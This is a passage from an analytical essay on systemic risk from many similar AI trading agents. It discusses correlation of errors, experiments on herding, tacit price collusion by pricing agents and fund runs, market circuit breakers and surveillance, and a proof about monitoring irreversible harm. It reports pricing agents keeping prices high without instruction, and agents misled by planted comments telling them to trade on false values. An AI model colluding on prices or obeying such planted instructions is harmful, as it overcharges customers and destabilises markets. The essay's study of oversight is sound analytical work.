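The *N* agents each contribute *s*² to the variance of the total, and the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs each contribute *rs*². Dividing the sum by *N*² gives the variance of the average, which is the formula above. As *N* grows, (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *r* does not change.

The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a multiple of *s*.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
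|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If each agent's order is typically off by $1,000, the combined error of 1,000 agents is typically about $32,000 when their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the combined error is about $548,000, and adding more agents of the same kind would barely lower the average error. For averaging out errors, the 1,000 agents are equivalent to about three independent ones.

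An inspector can measure *s* by testing one agent, but *r* is a property of pairs, so agents that each pass a strict limit on *s* could still move a market together. However, a laboratory can estimate *r* before deployment by giving the agents the same situations and comparing their responses. The formula is a reason to test agents together, which is less demanding than monitoring them live.

### How alike the models are

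In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven language models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They divided each trading decision into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards what the asset is worth. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying explained by the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a response to recent price trends or analysts' opinions. It can be well reasoned, but it moves the price for reasons unrelated to the gap between price and value.

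Each model responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the part the gap explained, and calculated how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The remainders matched more closely when the two models were more capable. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. Neither measures trading skill. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of the similarity.

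The non-corrective part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would still leave a variance of 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. Averaging eight models this similar would cut the typical error by only about 26 percent, compared with 65 percent if they were independent.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six data points. The two measures of capability also sometimes disagree badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano has one of the study's highest Chatbot Arena scores and one of its lowest MMLU-Pro scores. Ross and colleagues do not know why capable models converge. They suggest that similar training data may lead models to pick up the same patterns, or that training on people's preferences may push them towards the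 same answers.

### When similar agents help and when they harm

The same researchers then built a simulated market to see what similar agents do to prices. It has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and falls to 90 after two thirds. Some traders are language-model agents, and others are "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. A market maker stands ready to trade with everyone, at buying and selling prices 0.5 percent apart. After each round the price changes by

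*δ* × (purchases − sales)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of traders and *δ* is how strongly prices respond to orders.

Ross and colleagues replaced a growing share of the noise traders with agents, using one model at a time. With every model, the price followed the true value more closely each time the share of agents increased. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of these models, but it placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so it corrected prices most slowly. The agents in these runs had good information about the asset's value, and their agreement moved the price toward that value.

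The result reversed when every agent received the same bad information. In each round, the agents read eight comments claiming that the asset value they had been given was 25 to 30 percent too high. Suppose the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120. An agent that accepts the comments divides 120 by 1.25, puts the value at 96 and sells when it should buy. With agents as the only traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Sonnet pushed the price the right way with 42 percent of its orders, Haiku with 54 percent and the Gemini model with 68 percent. When the comments were mixed and vague, every order by all three models pushed the price the right way.

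This is good evidence that a shared source of information can turn agents from a stabilising influence into a destabilising one, but weaker evidence that agents would do this unprompted, because the comments contained instructions to trade on the lower figure. An examiner could also have found the weakness by showing the same comments to a single agent. That test could not have shown how much damage the weakness would do, since the damage depends on how much of the market such agents control.

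The market simulation varied the agents' share of trading but not their number, so it did not test the formula's prediction that adding agents cannot reduce the risk below a certain level. Ross and colleagues list that test as future work.

They do analyse markets with several families of models. An agent's non-corrective behaviour has one component that it shares with its own family, one that it shares with every agent in the market, and one of its own. Suppose these account for 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families 0.2. If five families each ran a fifth of a very large population, the average correlation would be 0.26, and the typical combined error would fall from 0.71*s* with a single family to 0.51*s*. Using several families would reduce the error, but it could not remove the component that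 all the agents share.

In the simulated market, most of that common component arose because the agents all began with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of money or shares at about the same time. Real investors' portfolios differ much more, so the simulation probably overstates this source of similarity. Shared news and data would still be a source of similarity among real investors.

### Herding

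Agents can also move together by copying one another. Economists call it herding when investors set aside their own information and follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do this in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing the 32 finance professionals studied in London with AI agents.

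In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time and can see the earlier trades. The price starts at 50 and changes after each trade. A trader who follows the private signal buys on good news and sells on bad news, while a trader who herds buys after many others have bought, whatever the signal.

Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In the simplest version, where following the signal is always the best choice, the agents followed it in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In a version where the price responds slowly to trades, the agents followed it in 97 percent and the professionals in 51 percent. The professionals ignored their signals and traded on the history in about a fifth of decisions, and the agents did so in 9 percent or fewer.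 When the agents did this, they traded against the crowd.

Their steadiness came partly from a mistake. Nearly two thirds of the agents' written explanations calculated the asset's value from the private signal alone and ignored what other people's trades had revealed. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal reasoned that the asset still had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 on average and cheap at that price. But the price already implied a chance of only 15.5 percent. With the bad signal, the chance falls to

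0.3 × 0.155 / (0.3 × 0.155 + 0.7 × 0.845),

or about 7 percent. The agent paid 15.52 for something worth about 7.

A firm would have a reason to correct that mistake. After Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47 percent of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's play money. Telling them only to act as professional traders who maximise profit changed little. Hansen and Lee treat the explicit guidance as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that financial institutions would probably do. If institutions do fine-tune their agents this way, commercial agents may herd more than the ones in the main experiment.

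In another variation, the experimenters used red for good signals and green for bad ones, and explained this in the instructions. Every copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade in every decision, buying on bad news and selling on good. With the usual colours, the models did about as well as before. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled both colour schemes. A tester who had tried only the usual colours would have approved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a thousand copies of it would then have made the same mistake whenever the colours were reversed.

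These results are consistent with those of Ross and colleagues, because agents can act alike without copying one another. Hansen and Lee gave traders separate private signals, whereas Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same commentary. The savers' agents at the hypothetical bank also do not copy one another, since each reads the same published interest rate. The Federal Reserve experiment is therefore reassuring about panics that spread by imitation, but it provides little evidence about simultaneous reactions to the same news. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave the effects of widespread reliance on similar models to other researchers.

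### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The best-known experiments on harmful combined behaviour are about prices. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pairs of simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which software keeps a running estimate of how well each action has worked, usually chooses the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random.

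In their main setting, each unit costs 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and sellers that openly colluded would charge about 1.92. The programs exchanged no messages and were not told to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices between these two levels and earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. With four sellers, they still earned more than half of that extra profit.

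The programs kept prices up by punishing cuts. Each seller earns about 0.34 a round at the collusive price of 1.92 and 0.22 at the competitive price. A seller that dropped its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 0.41, a gain of 0.07. If the rival responded with even one round of competitive prices, the seller would lose about 0.11, more than it had gained. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both gradually returned to high prices over the next several rounds.

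Programs of this kind have to learn in the market for a long time, which would be expensive for a real business, but language models do not need this training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that two pricing agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Reminding the agents that a lower price than the rival's usually sells more units reduced prices, but not to the competitive level. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites both pricing studies and lists related findings from auctions and financial trading.

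Tacit collusion fits premise 3 well. Each seller's program tries to make money, as its owner asked, and a competitive seller would also match a rival's price cut. An inspector could still learn something from one program by pairing it with a scripted rival and watching for the pattern of punishment and recovery. To know how much customers are overpaying, the inspector would need every seller's prices and an estimate of the competitive price.

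### Runs on a simulated fund

Learning programs that benefit from cooperating in one market can harm themselves in another. Anand and colleagues put AI investors into a simulated mutual fund, which pools investors' money and pays them when they redeem (sell back) their shares. Early redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, leaving less for the investors who stay. The researchers chose a fund partly because asset managers are adopting AI quickly, but runs on banks and on stablecoins (digital currencies meant to hold a fixed value) have a similar structure.

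Whether an investor should redeem depends on the health of the fund's investments. If they are very weak, the fund will fail anyway, so everyone should redeem. If they are very strong, the fund would survive even if everyone left, so everyone should stay. In between, each investor should stay if the others stay and redeem if the others redeem, so in theory either nobody redeems or everybody does.

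Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the bank's research bulletin, report that Q-learning investors all redeemed even when the fund was strong, once there was some risk that it would default. The researchers trace this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults, an average of 1.8. If a program had learned that average and moved its estimate halfway towards each new result, a single default would lower the estimate to 0.9. The program would then usually redeem, so it would rarely get the results it needed to correct the estimate.

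Language-model investors avoided this trap, and none redeemed when the fund was strong. But they behaved unpredictably when its health was middling. Copies of the same model with the same instructions wrote different predictions of what the other investors would do, so some redeemed and others stayed. Their decisions became consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's health. The Q-learning investors did not improve when given such estimates.

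The Q-learning result is weaker support for premise 3 than it first seems, because a program that abandons a sound fund loses its owner money, and a test of that program alone could reveal the problem. The language models are a better example, because each one's decision was reasonable given what it expected the others to do. A supervisor who tested a single copy could not have predicted how many would redeem. In this case the trouble came from too little agreement among the agents, so a supervisor could not judge a market's safety from a single measure of similarity.

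### From the laboratory to real markets

These experiments leave out much of what real markets contain. Ross and colleagues point out that theirs has one asset, whose value does not depend on the trading, and traders who do not adapt their strategies. They think the missing features could strengthen or weaken the effects they found. Their market also has no well-informed human investor. In a real market, someone who noticed a share worth $120 selling for $95 could buy it and help restore the price. That protection would be weaker if most investors relied on similar models, or if the fall were over before a person could place an order.

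The simulations were also small. Ross and colleagues ran each condition of their market three or five times, and Hansen and Lee's traders worked in rounds of eight trades each. Hansen and Lee's models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest of them avoided the colour error, so better models may remove some shared mistakes, but Ross and colleagues' findings suggest that other similarities will grow.

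Algorithms already interact constantly in share trading. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that programs based on machine learning account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. Few of these programs are agents that plan for themselves, since professional traders still mostly use language models for research and other inputs. Herding is also hard to study in the field because, as Hansen and Lee describe, traders who copy one another and traders who respond independently to the same news can produce identical records, though the two behaviours call for different remedies.

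The clearest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, such as how often they changed them. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent on average when both did. The inference could be wrong for individual stations, but the pattern is what tacit collusion would produce. A study of one station's software would have missed this harm, because it appeared only where both rivals used such software.

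That harm built up over months, and economists later found it in ordinary price records. Premise 3 can therefore be true in a market where people have plenty of time to respond. The case for overseers that act at machine speed needs evidence of harm that is both collective and fast, and so far that evidence comes mostly from financial trading and simulations.

British regulators' warnings have become more specific over the past year. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no such threat from AI in financial markets at the time, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports a November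 2026 speech in which Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Financial Policy Committee made a similar assessment that month, covering agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These warnings are about what could happen, and they match the laboratory findings but add no new evidence.

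The Bank of England's joint simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) may supply some evidence. BIS's *Project Logos* describes a simulated market in which language-model agents will act as asset managers, deciding how to divide money among investments. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions. They want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

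The comparison with rule-following managers is useful because a market can push every investor in the same direction whatever software they use. If both kinds of manager sold together after a shock, the shock or a shared constraint would be the likely cause. If only the language models sold together, their similarity would be the better explanation, and supervisors would have a reason to limit how much money depends on similar models. The project was still under way in June 2026. Its market is designed for portfolio decisions, so it will not directly measure how fast savers' agents would withdraw their money from a bank.

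## Whether automated monitoring and halts work in markets

US exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 percent in one day. Share markets have therefore used automated safeguards against combined behaviour for almost forty years, and regulators have studied the results in detail.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, led the fall. It trades on the Chicago exchange CME, and investors use it to bet on the whole share market or insure against a fall. The timeline draws on testimony by the exchange's owner, CME Group, and on two reports by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The reports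 are *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and, from that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large investor's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares the investor owns |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3 percent |
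| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at about 1,056.50 points, and the price reaches 1,097 within three minutes |
| 2:51 | The investor's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares have recovered, though some had traded at one cent |

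The investor's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would sell 4,500 contracts if 50,000 had changed hands in that minute, and 12,600 if fast traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 140,000. The program sold more when trading was heavy, as if the market could absorb more, but much of that trading came from firms that did not want to keep what they bought.

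The staff found no evidence that a typing error or hacking had set off the crash, and the investor had made hedges of similar size before. The crash is therefore a real case of the fast, collective harm that premise 3 describes, except that at least one participant had not been behaving acceptably. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini, including on the day of the crash.

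CME's software halted trading in response to a predicted price move. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. The software checks whether the latest price would trigger a chain of these orders that would move the E-mini more than six points in either direction. If so, it pauses the market so that buyers can arrive.

Five seconds is too short for a person to reassess the market, so the buyers who returned were probably other programs, or people who had already decided to buy. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is one event, and nobody can know whether the price would have begun to recover at 2:45:33 anyway.

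Shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed.

The market-wide halt for shares did not take effect because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

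### How today's halts work

Exchanges and regulators took years after the crash to rewrite both kinds of safeguard. Under the present market-wide rule, a shared data processor compares the S&P 500 with its previous closing value every second. A fall of 7 percent or 13 percent stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market until the next day.

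The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the thresholds have been repeatedly revised. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms. In 1988 the exchanges set the lower threshold at a 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12 percent. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the figure to 350 in early 1997, but by that October 350 points was only 4.5 percent, and the rule halted a market that SEC staff thought could have kept trading. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10 percent. They lowered it to 7 percent after the 2010 crash failed to trigger it.

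The SEC approved price bands for individual shares. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes how they work. The processor averages a share's trades over the last five minutes to get a reference price. For large companies' shares priced above $3, nobody may trade more than 5 percent above or below the reference price, and for most other shares the limit is 10 percent. The reference price changes only when the average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and at most once every 30 seconds.

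Suppose a large company's shares have traded at about $100, so the bands are $95 and $105. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $95, the share enters a limit state, and buyers have 15 seconds to take every share on offer at that price. If they do, or if the sellers cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction. The 15 seconds are meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in what the company is worth.

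The pauses that the bands replaced took effect only after at least one trade at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a share. The bands prevent such trades.

Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, counted how often the bands led to limit states and pauses over a period of less than four months. Among large companies' shares and the busiest funds, limit states occurred on 28 percent of days and pauses on 18 percent. Among all other shares, both occurred every day. Most limit states ended within the 15 seconds, and after a pause prices tended to return to the range allowed before it. This suggests that many pauses interrupted a temporary shortage of buyers, as intended, but also that a share can hit its band without any news about the company.

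Compared with the older pauses, the bands halted trading in large companies' shares less often and in smaller companies' shares more often. Cancelled trades, the study's rough measure of errors, did not become less common. The study covers the scheme's early years, and the exchanges have since changed some of the rules, including the wider bands that applied at the start and end of the day.

### 24 August 2015

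The new rules faced their first serious test on Monday, August 24, 2015, after a weekend of bad news. SEC staff describe that morning in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), which is summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a share, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

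A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 should have halted the whole market, but the rule, though it worked as written, did not trigger because the index understated the fall. The index bottomed out at 5.2 percent down, while the shares that SPY held had fallen about 8 percent on other venues. S&P calculated the index from prices on each share's main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange, which uses human staff to open shares on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there by 9:35, and the index was still using Friday's prices for the rest.

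Meanwhile, the price bands for individual securities triggered 1,278 halts. According to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, more than 80 percent of the halts involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy the fund when it costs less than its holdings and sell the shares it holds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes fund prices in free fall while nearly half of the underlying shares had not opened in New York. Without those share prices, traders could not tell whether a fund was cheap.

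In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the halts to a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of willing buyers and sellers. Each pause responded to a real disturbance in one security. But a safeguard for slow openings in New York had helped create the disturbance, and neither the market-wide rule nor the bands took account of that.

### March 2020

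The market-wide halt next stopped trading at the start of the pandemic, four times in eight trading days. The table gives the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

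The halts worked as intended, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds in time. After each halt, every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled reopening, and second-to-second price swings soon settled to about the level of other days that turbulent spring. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds.

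People were involved throughout. On each of the four days, staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index reached 7 percent, and kept it open until everything had reopened. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after hearing the announcement on the call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the delay.

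The group's verdict deserves somewhat less weight because many of its members run the halts or trade through them. Prices also kept falling after every reopening, though a halt is only supposed to give buyers time and cannot make shares worth more. It is hard to tell whether the swings would have settled just as quickly without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to find out with a comparison method designed to isolate the halts' effect. Immediately after reopening, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. On balance, the study's findings favour the halts.

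### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt might cause the panic it is meant to stop. Someone who has borrowed money to buy shares cannot sell them during a halt, so they have a reason to sell as prices approach the threshold that triggers one. Their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a halt. In the model, as the market nears the threshold for a halt, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. The researchers report that real trading data support these predictions. A circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices in the model, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers worked.

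The evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that halt thresholds did not pull prices toward them. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group noted that the index fell 6.1 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and 12.2 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent threshold. This is only weak evidence against a magnet effect, because four halts in eight days of one crisis are a very small sample. Volatility near a threshold is also hard to interpret, because whatever drove the market down 6 percent would make prices volatile with or without a halt at 7 percent.

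Market-wide halts worked less well in China, where they came into force in January 2016, stopped trading on the 4th and 7th, and were withdrawn by the 8th. A fall of 5 percent paused the market for 15 minutes and a fall of 7 percent closed it for the day, so after the pause a further fall of two points would stop investors from selling until the next morning. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed the market's adjustment to news.

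The US halt of October 1997 had much the same flaw. Trading resumed after the first pause, and 24 minutes later the market hit a second threshold and closed for the day. The working group attributed some of the selling in between to the closeness of the two thresholds and the threat of closure. The magnet effect therefore seems to be stronger when the next threshold is close and would stop trading for a long time.

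This matters for any halt on AI agents' transactions. Suppose the hypothetical bank announced that it would freeze withdrawals once a tenth of its ready cash had been withdrawn. Only the first 20,000 savers would get their money, so every agent that knew the rule would have a reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. People have to notice that a threshold is near before they can rush to withdraw, but agents could continuously track how close it was.

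### From halting to detecting

A single number is enough to trigger a halt, but finding out who caused a fall requires detailed records. US regulators had no common record in 2010, and the consolidated audit trail now fills much of that gap. Exchanges and brokers must report every order in US shares and share options, from its receipt through each change, each transfer to another firm, and its cancellation or execution. Each report is time-stamped and identifies the firms involved and the customer, so an investigator can follow one customer across many exchanges. The rule does not require firms to report what software chose the order, so a thousand accounts run by copies of one AI model would look like unrelated customers placing similar orders.

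Surveillance software searches trading records for suspicious patterns such as spoofing, to which Sarao later pleaded guilty. A spoofer places large sell orders that he does not want anyone to accept. Other traders see them, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers. He then buys from them cheaply and cancels the sell orders. The software can look for accounts that repeatedly place large orders on one side of the market, trade on the other, and cancel the large orders seconds later.

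This pattern proves very little on its own, because honest dealers also cancel most of their orders as prices move. An alert goes to an analyst at the broker, exchange or regulator, who looks at the trader's history, may ask for an explanation, and either closes the case or passes it to investigators. European market-abuse rules require firms to include an appropriate level of human analysis in their monitoring. Regulators and courts impose penalties months or years later. Sarao was charged almost five years after the 2010 crash.

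The number of alerts depends heavily on how rare the offence is. Let *p* be the share of trading episodes that involve manipulation, *d* the share of those that the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent episodes that it flags by mistake. The proportion of alerts that are genuine is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a market has 10 million episodes a day and 100 of them are manipulative. Software that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags one innocent episode in a thousand produces 90 genuine alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of alerts are genuine. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the market needs about 315 analysts working eight-hour days. Cutting the false-alert rate to one in ten thousand would reduce that to 34 analysts, but there would still be eleven false alerts for every genuine one.

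Analysts can tolerate these odds because a mistaken alert wastes 15 minutes. The same accuracy can be unacceptable for intervention, because a system that froze an account at each alert would stop about a hundred innocent traders for every manipulator.

### Supervisors' own AI in 2026

Better sorting of alerts is the most obvious use for AI, and some supervisors have started on it. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports a 24 June speech in which Nikhil Rathi said the UK's Financial Conduct Authority was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The regulator has a billion rows of data a day to work with, and reading them all at one row a second would take nearly 35,000 people working eight hours each.

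Rathi's phrase referred to a system that would help the regulator find market abuse sooner, alongside supervisors' own judgement, not to one that would stop trading. This fits the limits Mills recommended to the same regulator, under which people make every decision to intervene.

The FCA also has a staffing problem unrelated to speed. It is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, such as law and accountancy firms, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. It plans to use generative AI to streamline supervision and sort the information that firms send in.

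Other agencies are moving the same way. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on 4 December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. In September the columnist Gillian Tett described a contest in Cambridge at which financial and other regulators from many countries looked at AI agents built for supervision. About 300 teams submitted proposals. Some agents tracked capital flows, and others watched for fraud, security weaknesses or market misconduct. Tett advises the initiative that hosted the event, so she is not a neutral observer.

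She also writes that many supervisors have wanted to understand how an AI model reaches its decisions, but because this is so difficult, large regulators are quietly turning towards tracking what models do, with safeguards such as kill switches and clear legal liability. That would make supervising AI more like supervising a share market, where a halt can take effect without anyone having to explain a trader's motives.

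These are mostly plans, prototypes and first uses. None of the reports gives measured rates of missed abuse or false alarms, so they are evidence that supervisors want such tools, but not yet that the tools work.

### Where halts stop working

Halts in share markets have three weaknesses that would matter more elsewhere. The most familiar is that a halt may not cover every exchange. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, but orders could still go to other exchanges, where there might be few buyers. Some people told the regulators that this made the falls worse, and others that the slowdown had gathered buyers and softened the falls. The regulators' staff left the question open in their preliminary report. The price bands introduced later apply to every exchange at once.

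*Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out that coordinated halts do not apply in US markets before the opening or in extended hours. On three of the four halt days in March 2020, the futures had hit their own overnight limit before shares opened. CME has since raised that limit from 5 to 7 percent to match the rule for shares.

A halt also requires a state in which the system can safely stop. When share trading stops, investors keep their shares, brokers keep their records, and the exchange can collect orders for a reopening auction. Investors who need cash are harmed, but a 15-minute delay is rarely ruinous. Other activities are harder to pause safely. A payment network that stops at noon may leave firms unable to pay wages. An agent halted halfway through a house purchase may have paid the deposit without having arranged the loan. When a bank freezes withdrawals,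 its customers still have bills to pay. Switching off trading algorithms causes a similar problem if, as Brunnermeier argues, they make up most of a market's buyers and sellers.

The last weakness is that some acts cannot be undone. Exchanges repaired much of the damage of 2010 by cancelling trades, and in March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. They could do this because a share trade is not final until money and shares change hands, which under current US rules happens on the next business day. A transfer of cryptocurrency is normally final within minutes, and a deleted file or a leaked secret may immediately be impossible to recover.

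### A proof about irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, study what monitoring can do about acts of this kind in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a population of agents built on the same AI model and overseen by automated guardrails and circuit breakers. They prove that the probability of an irreversible system-wide disaster depends only on the rate at which such disasters arise, and is the same under every policy the overseers could follow while the agents are running.

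A simplified version shows the idea. If irreversible disasters arise at a constant rate of *h* a year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

1 − exp(−*hT*).

With *h* at 0.02, or one disaster every fifty years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 percent. An overseer that detects each disaster instantly and halts everything would not lower that chance, because the act is already done by then. Halving *h* beforehand would cut it to about 9.5 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works, and in particular that regulators should limit how far institutions depend on any single AI model.

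The proof assumes commit-exogeneity, which means that nothing the overseers do affects when an irreversible act goes through. A companion result about a single agent assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. If an overseer could block a share *m* of the disasters before they took effect, the rate would fall to (1 − *m*)*h*. Blocking half of them would lower the rate exactly as much as halving *h* by prevention.

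The assumption seems to hold for a single fast act that looks innocent, such as one message that gives away a password, but not for a payment that waits in a queue, where an overseer can hold it before it goes out. Price bands also apply before the trade. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count them as prevention, in which case the important division is between checks before an act and checks after it, whether or not a machine performs them.

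The assumption fits a bank run poorly. The bank's failure may be irreversible, but it results from 200,000 separate transfers over more than six minutes. A limit that took effect after 40 seconds would stop the run with nine tenths of the cash still in the bank. A limit can also stop other harms that accumulate before they become severe, provided that somebody is measuring the total.

The two economists say that their numbers are illustrative and that the central problem they leave unsolved is fitting the model to data from real deployments. Their account of incentives may hold up better than the impossibility result. Where trouble spreads between institutions, each bears only part of the losses from its own failure and so spends too little on prevention. This is a reason for regulation whether or not overseers can intercept some disasters.

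### What an economy of agents lacks

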